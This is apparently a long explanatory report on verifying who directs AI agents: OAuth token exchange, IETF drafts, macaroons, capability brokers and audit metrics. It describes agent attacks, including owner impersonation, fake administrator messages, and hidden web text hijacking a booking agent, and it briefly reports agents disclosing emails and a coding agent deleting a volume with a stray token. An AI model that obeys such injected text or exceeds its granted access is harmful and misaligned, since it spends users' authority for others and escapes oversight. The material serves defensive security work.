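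The agents were right to refuse, but their check was weak. They asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy's account replied, "I am still me, your creator." Anyone who had stolen the account could have written the same thing. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both relied on that one account. The agents also left no way for an owner who really had lost his accounts to regain control. A company would normally have an administrator verify the person by other means, but these agents had nobody like that to ask.

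Other attacks failed more clearly. One agent refused to pass on a fake system announcement with hidden instructions for other agents, and it ignored messages formatted to look like administrator commands. Jarvis, which had disclosed Danny's emails, refused to alter the stored records directly, even after a non-owner pointed out that it technically could. An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email. In these cases the request looked harmful, so the agent could refuse without knowing who was asking. Reading out a mailbox is harmless when the owner asks, so the agent has to know who is asking before it can decide whether to comply.

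### How far the results reach

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The results are also weak evidence about which model is safer. Ash, which fell for an impersonation, used Kimi, while Doug and Mira, which resisted one, used Claude, but the attacks came through different channels and relied on different stories.

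The setup was also more exposed than OpenClaw's makers recommend. In a web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow the software's security advice to keep untrusted people from having direct access to an agent's chat channels. Futurism's *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster* quotes the documentation as assuming "one trusted operator boundary", while noting that nothing stops several people from controlling the same agent. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how an OpenClaw agent would behave if it talked only to its owner. But even with the chat closed to them, strangers could still have reached the agents by email. Natalie overloaded the mail server used by Doug and Mira by sending about ten emails with large attachments, and most people want an email assistant to accept mail from strangers.

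Some details are also uncertain. The original paper says that one conversational loop between Ash and Flux lasted at least nine days, while the web version, which links to the raw logs, says it lasted about an hour. This discrepancy doesn't affect the impersonation case, which both versions describe in the same way.

Security research on such agents has continued with *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates OpenClaw-like agents, and *X-AgentRed* (2026), which red-teams personal agents that use several services. To measure how well newer models recognise their owners, researchers would need to repeat the same impersonation many times with each model, in both new and continuing conversations. They would also need to test with and without a check outside the model, because a model that is rarely fooled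 may still be unsafe if one mistake lets a stranger delete everything.

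## OAuth token exchange: naming every party when a task is handed on

An agent can be wrong about who is giving it orders, so the payment service in Alice's case needs better evidence than the booking agent's word that it is acting for her. Companies usually provide this evidence with OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing a password. Alice logs in to an *authorization server*, a service that issues and signs tokens, and approves what the planning agent may do. The server then gives the planning agent an access token to present to other services. The token is often a *JSON Web Token* (JWT), a signed list of statements called *claims*. The "sub" claim (for "subject") identifies the person the token is about. Other claims give the issuer ("iss"), the service that should accept the token ("aud", for "audience"), the permissions ("scope") and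 the expiry time ("exp"). Altering any claim invalidates the signature. OAuth works well for one handover, from a person to a program, but Alice's booking also involves a second, from the planning agent to the booking agent.

### Trading one token for another

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade a token it holds for a new one that suits the next step. The IETF published this standard, also known as RFC 8693, in January 2020, before today's AI agents existed. Assume for now that the planner, the booking agent and the payment service all trust the same authorization server. When the planner hands on the hotel booking, the exchange goes as follows:

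1. The planner sends the server a *subject token*, which represents Alice, and an *actor token*, which represents the planner itself. It also says where it wants to use the new token and which permissions it needs.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the planner may act for Alice. Her token may contain a "may_act" claim that names the party allowed to do so.
3. The server issues a new token for use with the booking agent. This token can have fewer permissions and a shorter life than the old one. In one of the standard's examples it lasts one minute.
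4. The planner calls the booking agent and presents the new token.

The standard lets each company decide whether the server must also authenticate the program making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

An exchange does not link the old token to the new one, so if Alice later withdraws the planner's access, the token the planner obtained for the booking agent may keep working until it expires. A company can build a way to cancel the new token too, but the standard doesn't provide one.

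### Impersonation and delegation

The actor token is optional. If the planner sends only Alice's token, the new token names only Alice:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "book-room charge-card"
}
```

The standard calls this *impersonation*, because the booking agent cannot tell the planner from Alice. It is safer than letting an agent use Ben's login at the furniture maker, since the server can limit the token to a few actions, a short time or a single use. But as in Ben's case, the log cannot show whether the person or the agent acted.

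If the planner sends both tokens, the server can issue one that shows *delegation*:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "planner-agent" },
  "scope": "book-room charge-card"
}
```

The "act" claim (for "actor") names the party acting for the subject. The booking agent can now see that the planner is making the request on Alice's behalf. The authorization server chooses between the two forms, so sending an actor token doesn't guarantee that the new token will name the actor.

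### After the second handover

To charge Alice's card, the booking agent makes an exchange of its own. It sends the token it has just received as the subject token and its own token as the actor token. The server returns this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planner-agent" }
  },
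  "scope": "charge-card"
}
```

The outer "act" claim identifies the agent that is calling now, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. Each further handover would add another layer. The standard restricts how the payment service may use these names.

| Part of the token | Value | May the payment service base its decision on it? |
|---|---|---|
| "sub" | alice | Yes |
| "iss", "aud", "scope" and "exp" | The issuer, audience, permissions and expiry time | Yes |
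| Outer "act" | booking-agent | Yes |
| Inner "act" | planner-agent | No, it is for information only |

The payment service can therefore refuse the charge if it has blocked the booking agent, but not because it distrusts the planner. It can still record the planner's name and look it up when Alice complains, so the inner name helps with attribution but not authorization.

Newer work does not fit easily with this rule. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) builds on token exchange and describes services whose policies consider both the original user and the services in between. A payment service with such a policy would need to get information about the planner from a source other than the inner "act" claim.

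The nested claims also leave out what each agent was allowed to do. The token doesn't show whether the planner ever had permission to charge the card, so the payment service has to trust the authorization server to have refused any exchange that would have widened the permissions. Alice's €400 limit is missing too, because "scope" is only a list of words such as "charge-card". A separate OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can express an operation's details, but both the authorization server and the payment service have to support it.

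### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the booking agent skips the second exchange and forwards the planner's token to the payment service. If the service checks the token's audience, it would reject the token because the audience is the booking agent. Without that check, it would accept the token and record the planner as the caller, and the log would not show the agent that chose the €640 room. The service can accept a forwarded token because most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Flanagan (2026) compares them to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. A standard called DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key, and the program using the token has to prove it holds the key. The booking agent could then use the planner's token only if the planner shared its key or signed the request for it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend key-bound tokens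 but acknowledge that companies still mostly use bearer tokens.

The chain ends if the booking agent pays with its company's API key. The key identifies the booking company, but the request contains no evidence about Alice or the planner. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar gap in the Model Context Protocol, where a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it. Reece (2026) notes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that an agent with a valid delegation token may also be able to use its principal's own credentials or a saved login session, so the token doesn't show that the agent acted under it. The coding agent that deleted the Railway volume used a stray token in this way.

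Another break occurs when two companies trust different issuers, as the booking company and the payment company probably would. Schwenkschuster and colleagues propose *identity chaining* to connect them. The booking agent first asks its own company's authorization server for a *grant*, a signed statement addressed to the payment company's server. The agent then presents the grant to that server, which checks the signature and issues its own access token. The two companies must already have agreed to trust each other's keys, and the payment company's server must reject any grant whose subject it cannot identify.

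Either server may add, change or remove claims. Some changes are necessary because Alice may be "alice" at the booking company and "customer-88213" at the payment company. Removing claims also protects privacy, because the booking company may decide that the payment company doesn't need to know which planner Alice uses. But the draft doesn't define how servers should represent the rewritten claims. If either server removes the planner's name, the payment service can recover it only by asking the booking company.

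An intermediary can also misreport who gave it the task. The authorization server copies names from the tokens it receives, so the booking agent cannot type in a false planner, but it can choose which tokens to send, and a busy booking agent holds tokens for many customers. If hidden text on a web page tricks it into using Alice's token to pay for Bob's room, the payment token will correctly name Alice, the booking agent and the planner, although Alice never asked for that room. Security engineers call a program that is tricked into using its authority for the wrong party a *confused deputy*. A dishonest company that runs its own authorization server can go further and sign a grant for a request Alice never made.

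### What a signature by each party would add

In the chain so far, the payment service sees only one signature, from whichever server issued the last token. The parties could instead each sign their own part of the handover:

- Alice's authorization server signs a statement that she allows the planner to book a room in Lisbon for at most €400.
- The planner signs a statement that it is passing this task to the booking agent, and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the first statement.
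- The booking agent signs its request to charge €640, and includes a fingerprint of the planner's statement.

The payment service could check each signature against the signer's public key and then compare €640 with €400. The booking company could not invent a request from the planner, because it doesn't have the planner's private key. The planner's operator would also find it hard to deny that the planner passed on the task. If the planner had left out Alice's limit, its own signed statement would show the omission, which her card statement does not. Otsuka and colleagues call for research on a two-way version in which each agent commits to both the party that gave it the task and the party it passes the task to.

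Even with these signatures, a planner misled by a malicious web page would sign a bad instruction as readily as a good one. The booking agent could also attach the signed statements for Alice's booking to Bob's room, unless those statements specified the hotel and dates. Alice herself normally signs nothing. Her authorization server confirms that someone logged in as Alice and clicked "approve", so the proof of human authorization depends on how secure that login is.

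### The case for authenticated delegation

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (January 2025), South, Marro and colleagues argue for naming both the person and the agent, so that a service can verify that a real person stands behind the agent and what that person has allowed. They propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with three linked tokens: one identifies the user, one describes the agent, and one records the user's delegation to that agent and its limits. They would also translate permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce. Alice's "at most €400" would become a number that the payment service could check, so the limit would no longer depend on two language models retaining it and passing it on.

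The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, with South as lead author, applies this argument to current practice. It recommends replacing tokens that name only the user with "on-behalf-of" tokens that name both the user and the agent, as the second token above does. For approvals after Alice has closed her browser, it points to CIBA, an existing standard that sends a request to the user's phone. Otsuka and colleagues object that this cannot keep up with how fast agents act. They are right if every step needs approval, but Alice could reasonably handle one request to approve an unusually large payment.

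The practical argument for this approach is that thousands of services already use OAuth, and they would need to add the agent's name to a token they already process. But a full chain would also reveal to the payment service which planner Alice uses, and the service needs this only if something goes wrong. If a company removes the planner's name to protect her privacy, it also weakens the evidence she may later want.

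### Proof at the third or fourth handover

Otsuka and colleagues claimed in April 2026 that no deployed protocol can cryptographically prove, at the third or fourth handover, which person authorized which agent to take which action. They based this on a review of about 80 sources, which is a reasonable guide to public standards but would probably miss a system a company had built privately.

Within one organisation, the claim is partly too strong. A nested "act" claim can list four agents as easily as two, and the server's signature protects the whole list. Any service that trusts the server therefore has signed evidence that the chain began with Alice. The service still has no proof that she authorised this particular charge, and its evidence depends on a single server being trustworthy.

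The claim is much stronger when the agents belong to different companies. Identity chaining comes closest to a counterexample, but it was still awaiting publication as a standard in October 2026, and it lets each server rewrite the names. Agnihotri (2026), in *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens*, reports an open-source implementation of two IETF drafts. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, writes that developers can already build identity chaining on software sold by his employer, Duende, although the company hasn't committed to supporting it formally. Neither shows companies using identity chaining to trace an agent's actions through four handovers. Block, a payments company, uses workload identities with OAuth in its live systems, but Otsuka and colleagues cite this as a success for authentication.

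Reece reached a similar conclusion in August. He writes that no widely deployed mechanism lets a service in one company independently verify a chain from another while also supporting narrowing permissions, a fixed principal, cancellation and a usable audit trail. Reece has a reason to emphasise this gap, because he is asking the IETF to take up the problem, but neither identity chaining nor transaction tokens closes it.

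### The drafts before the IETF

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. A draft carries more weight once a working group *adopts* it, which means the group develops it together. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the OAuth group alone. Some drafts relevant to agents have also gone to WIMSE, the working group on workload identity.

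*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), which the OAuth group has adopted, describes a token that carries the identities of the user and the programs through a series of calls inside one company. Once Alice's charge reached the payment company, its fraud check and its ledger could both read the same signed details. Such a token may reveal how the company's systems work, so it should not leave the company. *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) proposes exchanging it at the boundary for a grant that contains only what the partner needs.

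*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the idea to agents. A token service would replace the token at each handover and record the change in a new claim, but leave "sub" and "act" as they were at the start. In ordinary token exchange, "act" changes at each handover to name the current agent. Under Raut's scheme, if the planner started the transaction, "act" would still name the planner when the booking agent called the payment service, so the service might attribute the call to the wrong agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses this sort of inconsistency by proposing one way to use "act" across several kinds of token. The companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), calls that profile intentionally narrow.

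Other drafts would identify the individual copy of an agent. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed that the "act" claim identify the running instance and that the token be tied to a key only this instance holds. The booking company could then tell which of its 3,000 copies had charged Alice. McGuinness has since replaced this draft. The OAuth group has adopted a related IETF draft on client attestation, in which a trusted party vouches for an instance without learning which service the instance will contact.

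AIMS, another proposal to WIMSE, would give an agent a credential that also identifies the person or organisation that owns it. This is closer to what Alice needs than a list of agents, but the draft's security section was still a placeholder ("TODO Security") when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it.

| Draft | What it would add | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | A way to carry Alice's identity between companies | Adopted by the OAuth group, approved and awaiting publication |
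| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | The same signed details throughout one company | Adopted by the OAuth group, which plans to submit it for approval in December |
| Client attestation | Evidence that an instance is genuine | Adopted by the OAuth group |
| Transaction token chaining (Fletcher) | A way to call a partner company without sending it internal details | Individual proposal |
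| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | A record of each handover between agents | Individual proposal |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | One consistent meaning for "act" | Individual proposal |
| Client instance assertion (McGuinness) | The identity of the copy that acted | Individual proposal, replaced by a successor |
| AIMS | A link from the agent to its owner | Individual proposal to WIMSE |
| Cross-organisation delegation (Reece) | Requirements for a solution, but no protocol | Individual proposal to WIMSE |

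The adopted drafts can carry Alice's name between companies and through the systems inside a single company. The drafts that try to record every agent, copy and owner in between are still individual proposals.

### Companies that have never dealt with each other

Identity chaining requires the companies to trust each other's keys in advance, which is impractical if Alice's planner may contact any hotel in the world. Reece therefore wants a payment service to be able to verify a chain from a company it has no prior agreement with. The service should not have to contact that company for every request, because this would be slow and would reveal where each agent was being used. But Alice may have cancelled the task five minutes ago, and a service that doesn't check with the company has to rely on a stored list of cancellations. Reece proposes that the service set a maximum age for the list and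 refuse requests once the list is older than that.

Reece separates two problems that arise when the payment service doesn't know a company. The service has to obtain the company's public key, which software can do automatically. It also has to establish that the key really belongs to that company, and Reece concedes that no protocol can eliminate this step. Someone has to link the key to the company at first contact, though later dealings can build on that link. Otherwise, a chain with four valid signatures could lead back to a made-up company, another stable name without an owner.

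### Asking Alice before the charge

The Transaction Authorization Challenge, an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, would make the payment service less dependent on the chain. As DeCock explains it, a service that receives a risky request can refuse to proceed until an authorized person approves. In Alice's case, the payment service would return a signed description of the €640 charge. The agents would pass it back, and any change they made to it would be detectable. Alice's authorization server would then show it to her. If she approved, the server would issue a token for that charge only, and the booking agent would try again.

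Alice would see the €640 charge before paying it, whichever party was at fault. At present, an agent often asks its user for approval, and the payment service cannot verify the answer. Under the draft, the agent would still deliver the evidence of Alice's decision, but in a token from the authorization server that the service could check against the charge. DeCock describes the draft as early. The draft would need Rich Authorization Requests to describe the charge, and Alice, like Ben, might start approving out of habit.

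Reece says such an approval should provably cover the exact action and its target, work only once, and come from someone other than the agent. The last condition fails if the agent runs under its principal's login, as Ben's agent did.

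## Capability tokens: handing on authority without naming the holder

Hidden text tricked the booking agent into paying for Bob's room with Alice's token. Every name in the token was correct, but the charge went through because Alice's permission covered any room. Limiting the permission to Alice's room would have blocked the charge no matter who presented the token, while adding more names to the token would not have.

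Supporters of capability tokens argue that a service can be safe without knowing who is calling, as long as every request comes with a narrow permission.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the one that held Tymshare's billing records. A customer who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler for its debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

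The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. Better identification would not have helped, because the operating system had already identified the program and the program had permission.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. This would have protected the billing records, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. The rule for whether a program could open a file grew to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

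Hardy's answer was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives the right to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability to one file instead of typing a file name. The compiler would use that capability for the debugging output and its own capability for the statistics. A customer who knew the billing file's name but had no capability to it could not direct the debugging output there.

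### Permissions instead of names

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares capabilities with access lists, which record who may use each resource. Someone has to keep the names on a list up to date, which is hard when programs constantly start and stop. Administrators therefore usually list whole user accounts, and every program a person runs gets all of that person's access. In a capability system, a program can start another and give it two of its fifty permissions without anyone registering the new program. This would be useful to a booking company with 3,000 short-lived agents.

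The owner of a resource can also cut off access without knowing who has it. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Alice shares access through a forwarder, a go-between that she controls. When she switches it off, it stops working for the person she gave it to and for anyone that person passed it to.

The argument is weaker in one respect for agents built on language models. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, as a form of the confused deputy problem, because the attacker uses the user's authority through the agent. Capabilities limit how much of that authority the attacker can use. But Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, so it would always have used the customer's capability for the customer's output. A booking agent that holds tokens for both Alice and Bob may let a language model choose between them,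 and hidden text can still influence that choice. It is safer for the company to give each running instance only one customer's token.

The agent must also have no other means of access, such as the stray token that let a coding agent delete the Railway volume. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

### How a macaroon narrows a permission

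Hardy's capabilities worked inside one computer, where the operating system could stop programs from forging them. Between companies, a permission has to travel as data, and cryptography has to protect it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a bearer token designed for this. Anyone who holds a *macaroon* can add restrictions, called *caveats*, without contacting the service that issued it. Narrowing a permission as it passes from one party to the next is called *attenuation*.

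The design uses HMAC, a keyed hash function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Nobody can feasibly compute the string without the key or work backwards from the string to the key. In a macaroon, each result becomes the key for the next step:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

*K* is a root key that only the issuing service knows, *id* is the token's number, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th caveat. The macaroon contains the number, the caveats in plain text, and only the last of the *s* values.

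Suppose the payment service gives Alice's planner macaroon number 7731, which is good for up to €400. At 14:00 the planner finds a room for €180 at a hotel called the Tejo. It wants the booking agent to be able to pay this hotel, within the next ten minutes, and to spend at most €200 in case there is a city tax. It adds three caveats:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 400 EUR")     from the payment service
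s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 200 EUR")     added by the planner
s3 = HMAC(s2, "payee = Hotel Tejo")    added by the planner
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 14:10")          added by the planner
```

The booking agent receives the token number, the four caveats and s4. When it tries to pay, the payment service looks up *K*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s4. If the two match, the service checks the request against every caveat, and a charge of €640 fails this check.

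The booking agent can narrow the permission further by using s4 as the key for a fifth caveat. To remove the time limit, it would have to present s3, which it never received and cannot work out from s4. If it changes "14:10" to "23:00", the payment service's calculation no longer produces s4. Adding "amount <= 1000 EUR" doesn't raise the €200 limit, because every caveat has to hold.

A thief who copies this macaroon at 14:03 can use it only to pay Hotel Tejo up to €200 before 14:10, so there is little reason to steal it. If Alice cancels, the payment service can delete the root key for number 7731, and every narrower token that anyone made from that macaroon stops working. OAuth token exchange does not link old and new tokens in this way.

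The €200 limit applies to each request, so the booking agent could charge €200 several times in ten minutes unless the payment service also keeps a running total. Only the payment service can check the macaroon, because checking it requires *K*. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that any service able to verify a macaroon could also use the key to forge one. This hardly matters when one payment service issues and checks the token, but it rules out a single macaroon that many unrelated companies can verify. Biscuit, a similar kind of token, avoids this problem by using public-key signatures, which are slower to compute.

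A caveat can also require evidence from someone else. The planner could make the macaroon valid only with a fresh statement from Alice's login service that she has approved the booking. The payment service could verify the statement without having any relationship with the login service or learning Alice's name. Birgisson and colleagues suggest using the same mechanism to require an auditing service to approve a request. A macaroon can therefore require someone to check who is acting, even if the payment service doesn't.

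Someone still has to decide which caveats to add. If the planner forgets the €200 limit, the token still permits €400, and the cryptography won't prevent that. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) gives the job of choosing permissions to a company's access server, which uses a small language model to match a user's request with the permissions it needs before any agent starts work. For about 91% of test tasks, the model found every permission needed, from more than 3,100 possibilities. In most of the other cases, an agent would presumably have lacked a permission it needed, which is annoying but safer than having too many.

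Macaroons are twelve years old and still not a formal standard, which Madden (2024) lists among the reasons not to use them. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed macaroon-based tokens for delegation between agents, but according to Prakash they have not released an implementation.

### What agent toolkits do by default

Developers who build agents usually start from a toolkit that connects a language model to its tools. In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi, in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined whether such software limits what an agent can do. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and asked whether the agent could still exceed the authority it had been given. They considered four threats:

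- *Confused deputy:* an attacker persuades an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's purposes.
- *Token theft:* an attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else.
- *Privilege escalation:* hidden instructions lead an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- *Compromised sub-agent:* an attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more access than its part of the task requires.

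From these they derived eight requirements for a secure system:

1. Cryptographic evidence links each agent's authority to a grant by a human.
2. A handover can narrow authority but never widen it.
3. A credential works only for the program that received it.
4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. The system replaces keys automatically.
6. When someone cancels a permission, the news promptly reaches the services that enforce it.
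7. A tamper-evident record connects every privileged action to a delegation chain.
8. Software outside the model decides what to allow.

Dantuluri and Sundi consider the eighth essential because, if the model decides what to allow, an attacker who controls the model also controls that decision. They compared three toolkits and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

| Software | How they tested it | Threats its defaults prevent | Requirements its defaults meet |
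|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it, with a script in place of the language model | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 version | Read the specification | Token theft, in part | One fully (short-lived credentials), five in part |

Only the LangGraph result comes from a test, in which the script requested tools outside the agent's task and LangGraph ran them. This is a fair test of whether the toolkit blocks a bad request, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would make one. None of the three toolkits is presented as an authorization system, and a careful developer can add checks, so the table describes defaults rather than what companies actually run. An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, found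 that LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit do not, by default, check the values in a tool call before carrying it out, which makes the LangGraph result more credible.

MCP does better because each token names its intended server, and that server checks the token outside the agent's model. However, MCP has no way to narrow authority when one agent hands a task to another. The rest of its score is less certain because Dantuluri and Sundi's two comparisons disagree. In their comparison of toolkits, they give MCP partial credit for key replacement and cancellation but none for an audit record. In their comparison of standards, they give it partial credit for an audit record but none for the other two.

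MCP servers often fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that sits between agents and their tools. When an agent hands on part of its task, the broker issues a new token that covers only that part, expires soon and works only for the receiving program, which the broker recognises by a SPIFFE-style workload identity. On every tool call, the broker checks the token without consulting the model and logs the delegation chain. The tokens use keyed hashes, as macaroons do, but an agent must ask the broker to narrow one.

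In a simple system built for comparison, all agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what to do. All four attacks succeeded against this system and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood eleven attacks on its design, such as removing a caveat or using a token derived from a cancelled one. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, some random and some altered copies of real ones. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

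These results show that the broker works as designed, but they are weak evidence of how much safer it would make a real company. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with the shared token because that token permitted everything. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks in the scenarios, and a real sub-agent might need hundreds of permissions. Rejecting 200,000 forgeries rules out a gross programming error, but any correct use of HMAC should give the same result. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on their finding that the sub-agent's reach depends on its task and doesn't grow with the size of the company. This limit follows from the design and is the best reason to adopt it.

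Both of them work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not connected the broker to any of the toolkits, tested it with a live language model or released its code. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it would handle the messier requests that real agents make.

The broker blocks the confused deputy only when a request goes beyond what someone delegated. If the booking agent is allowed to spend up to €200 at Hotel Tejo, and hidden text on the hotel's page causes it to book a windowless room for €199, the request satisfies every caveat and the broker lets it through.

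### Who spent the €200?

The broker's protection against theft depends on knowing which program holds the token. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed this when they gave a simulated thief both a stolen token and the victim's workload identity, and the token worked. They had assumed that attackers could not obtain such an identity. Their experiment is therefore good evidence for combining narrow permissions with identity, but not for doing without identity.

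A caveat can bind a macaroon to its holder by requiring a signature from a particular private key, much as DPoP does for OAuth tokens. The key doesn't have to belong to a named person or a registered agent, but it lets the payment service recognise the same holder again, which is a basic form of identity. Alice may not need this binding for small payments, since a ten-minute limit and a €200 cap make theft unprofitable. Binding matters more for a token that can delete a company's database, because a thief could do that with a single request.

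Alice also wants to know who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose she finds a €190 charge for a room she never asked for. The record shows macaroon 7731, its caveats and a valid signature. The booking agent, a sub-agent or someone who copied the token in transit may have made the charge. Dantuluri and Sundi credit macaroons with tracing authority back to a human, but not with providing an audit record. The payment service can show Alice that the authority was originally hers, but not who used it.

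Veski and colleagues had to reintroduce agents' names even to decide which requests to allow. In their system, a request succeeds only if every agent that handled it has permission for the action, so each agent must add its name to the macaroon. This works if the agents are honest, but a dishonest one could add the name of an agent with more access instead of its own, or secretly pass the token to someone else. Their remedies are a network component that adds verified names automatically, or a signature by every agent.

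Including names sacrifices some of the speed that makes macaroons attractive. Without signatures, adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds, against 0.30 for OAuth token exchange. But a complete request took 10.8 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model, so the difference would be unnoticeable today. Signed tokens can also stay small if the format is sensible. The version that Veski and colleagues tested wrapped each signed token inside the next and exceeded 500 megabytes at a hundred restrictions, while Prakash reports that signed Biscuit tokens grow by less than 400 bytes at each handover.

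In Prakash's scheme, each agent signs an entry that lists the giver, the receiver and the purpose of the handover. A sub-agent that exists for one task can use its own public key as its name, so nobody has to register it in advance. Once the sub-agent is gone, the key itself is no use to an investigator, but the entry that introduced the sub-agent has the signature of the agent that gave it the task.

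### Horton: assigning responsibility along with authority

Researchers in the capability tradition worked on this problem long before AI agents. In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), Miller, Donnelley and Karp accepted the objection that anonymous permissions leave nobody to blame, but argued that blame alone is not enough. A wiki can be open to edits by strangers because their permissions don't let them alter the old versions of its pages. Any damage can then be repaired, and a record of who is responsible makes it possible to block them from causing more.

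Their protocol, Horton, attaches a responsible party to each permission as it changes hands. It was designed for software objects, but in Alice's booking it would work roughly like this:

1. The planner asks the payment service to create separate access for the booking company.
2. The payment service creates it, labels it with the booking company's identity, which can be just a cryptographic key, and seals it so that only the booking company can open it.
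3. The planner passes the sealed access to the booking agent.
4. The booking agent opens it and checks that it came from the payment service. From then on, the payment service logs its requests under the booking company's label.

The seal prevents the planner from using the new access itself and letting the booking company take the blame. If the booking agent misbehaves, the payment service can shut off that agent's access without affecting the planner's. The planner could skip the procedure and share its own access with the booking agent, but the payment service would then hold the planner responsible for whatever the booking agent did.

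Horton also lets a service deal with strangers. A new key might belong to an independent company, or the planner might have invented it to avoid blame. The payment service can keep holding the planner responsible for what happens under the new label until it has reason to believe that the booking company is independent. For an agent with no known owner, this is a better starting point than a bare name, because somebody the service already deals with has vouched for the agent.

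Miller and colleagues published working code for Horton, but their short workshop paper contains no trial with real users or companies. Horton's logs are weaker evidence than the signed statements discussed earlier. Each party keeps its own log for its own decisions, and Horton was deliberately designed not to give anyone proof that would convince an outsider. The payment service could use its log to decide whom to block, but if the booking company denied making the €190 charge, Alice would have to trust the payment service's account.

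## The IETF audit proposal: records that follow a task between organisations

When Alice disputes the €640 charge, the payment service can find the booking agent's call in its log. The log doesn't show that her planner requested the booking, because that happened between two other companies' machines. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap. In its example, Agent A hands a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the software picked the add-on while the task was running.

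### Measuring how much a log can recover

Each action has a responsibility chain, which runs from whoever carried it out back to the person who wanted it. Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how much of this chain an investigator can recover. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the investigator can recover the whole chain. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of parties the investigator can recover, counting back from the action and stopping at the first gap.

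Suppose the combined logs for Alice's booking contain five actions:

| Action | True chain | Parties in the log | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner searches for hotels | Planner, Alice | Planner, Alice | 2 of 2 |
| Booking agent checks prices | Booking agent, planner, Alice | Booking agent | 1 of 3 |
| Booking agent reserves a room | Booking agent, planner, Alice | Booking agent, Alice | 1 of 3 |
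| Payment service charges the card | Payment service, booking agent, planner, Alice | Payment service, booking agent | 2 of 4 |
| Email sub-agent sends a confirmation | Email sub-agent, booking agent, planner, Alice | All four | 4 of 4 |

Two of the five chains are complete, so:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.4, \qquad \mathrm{ACD} = \frac{2+1+1+2+4}{5} = 2$$

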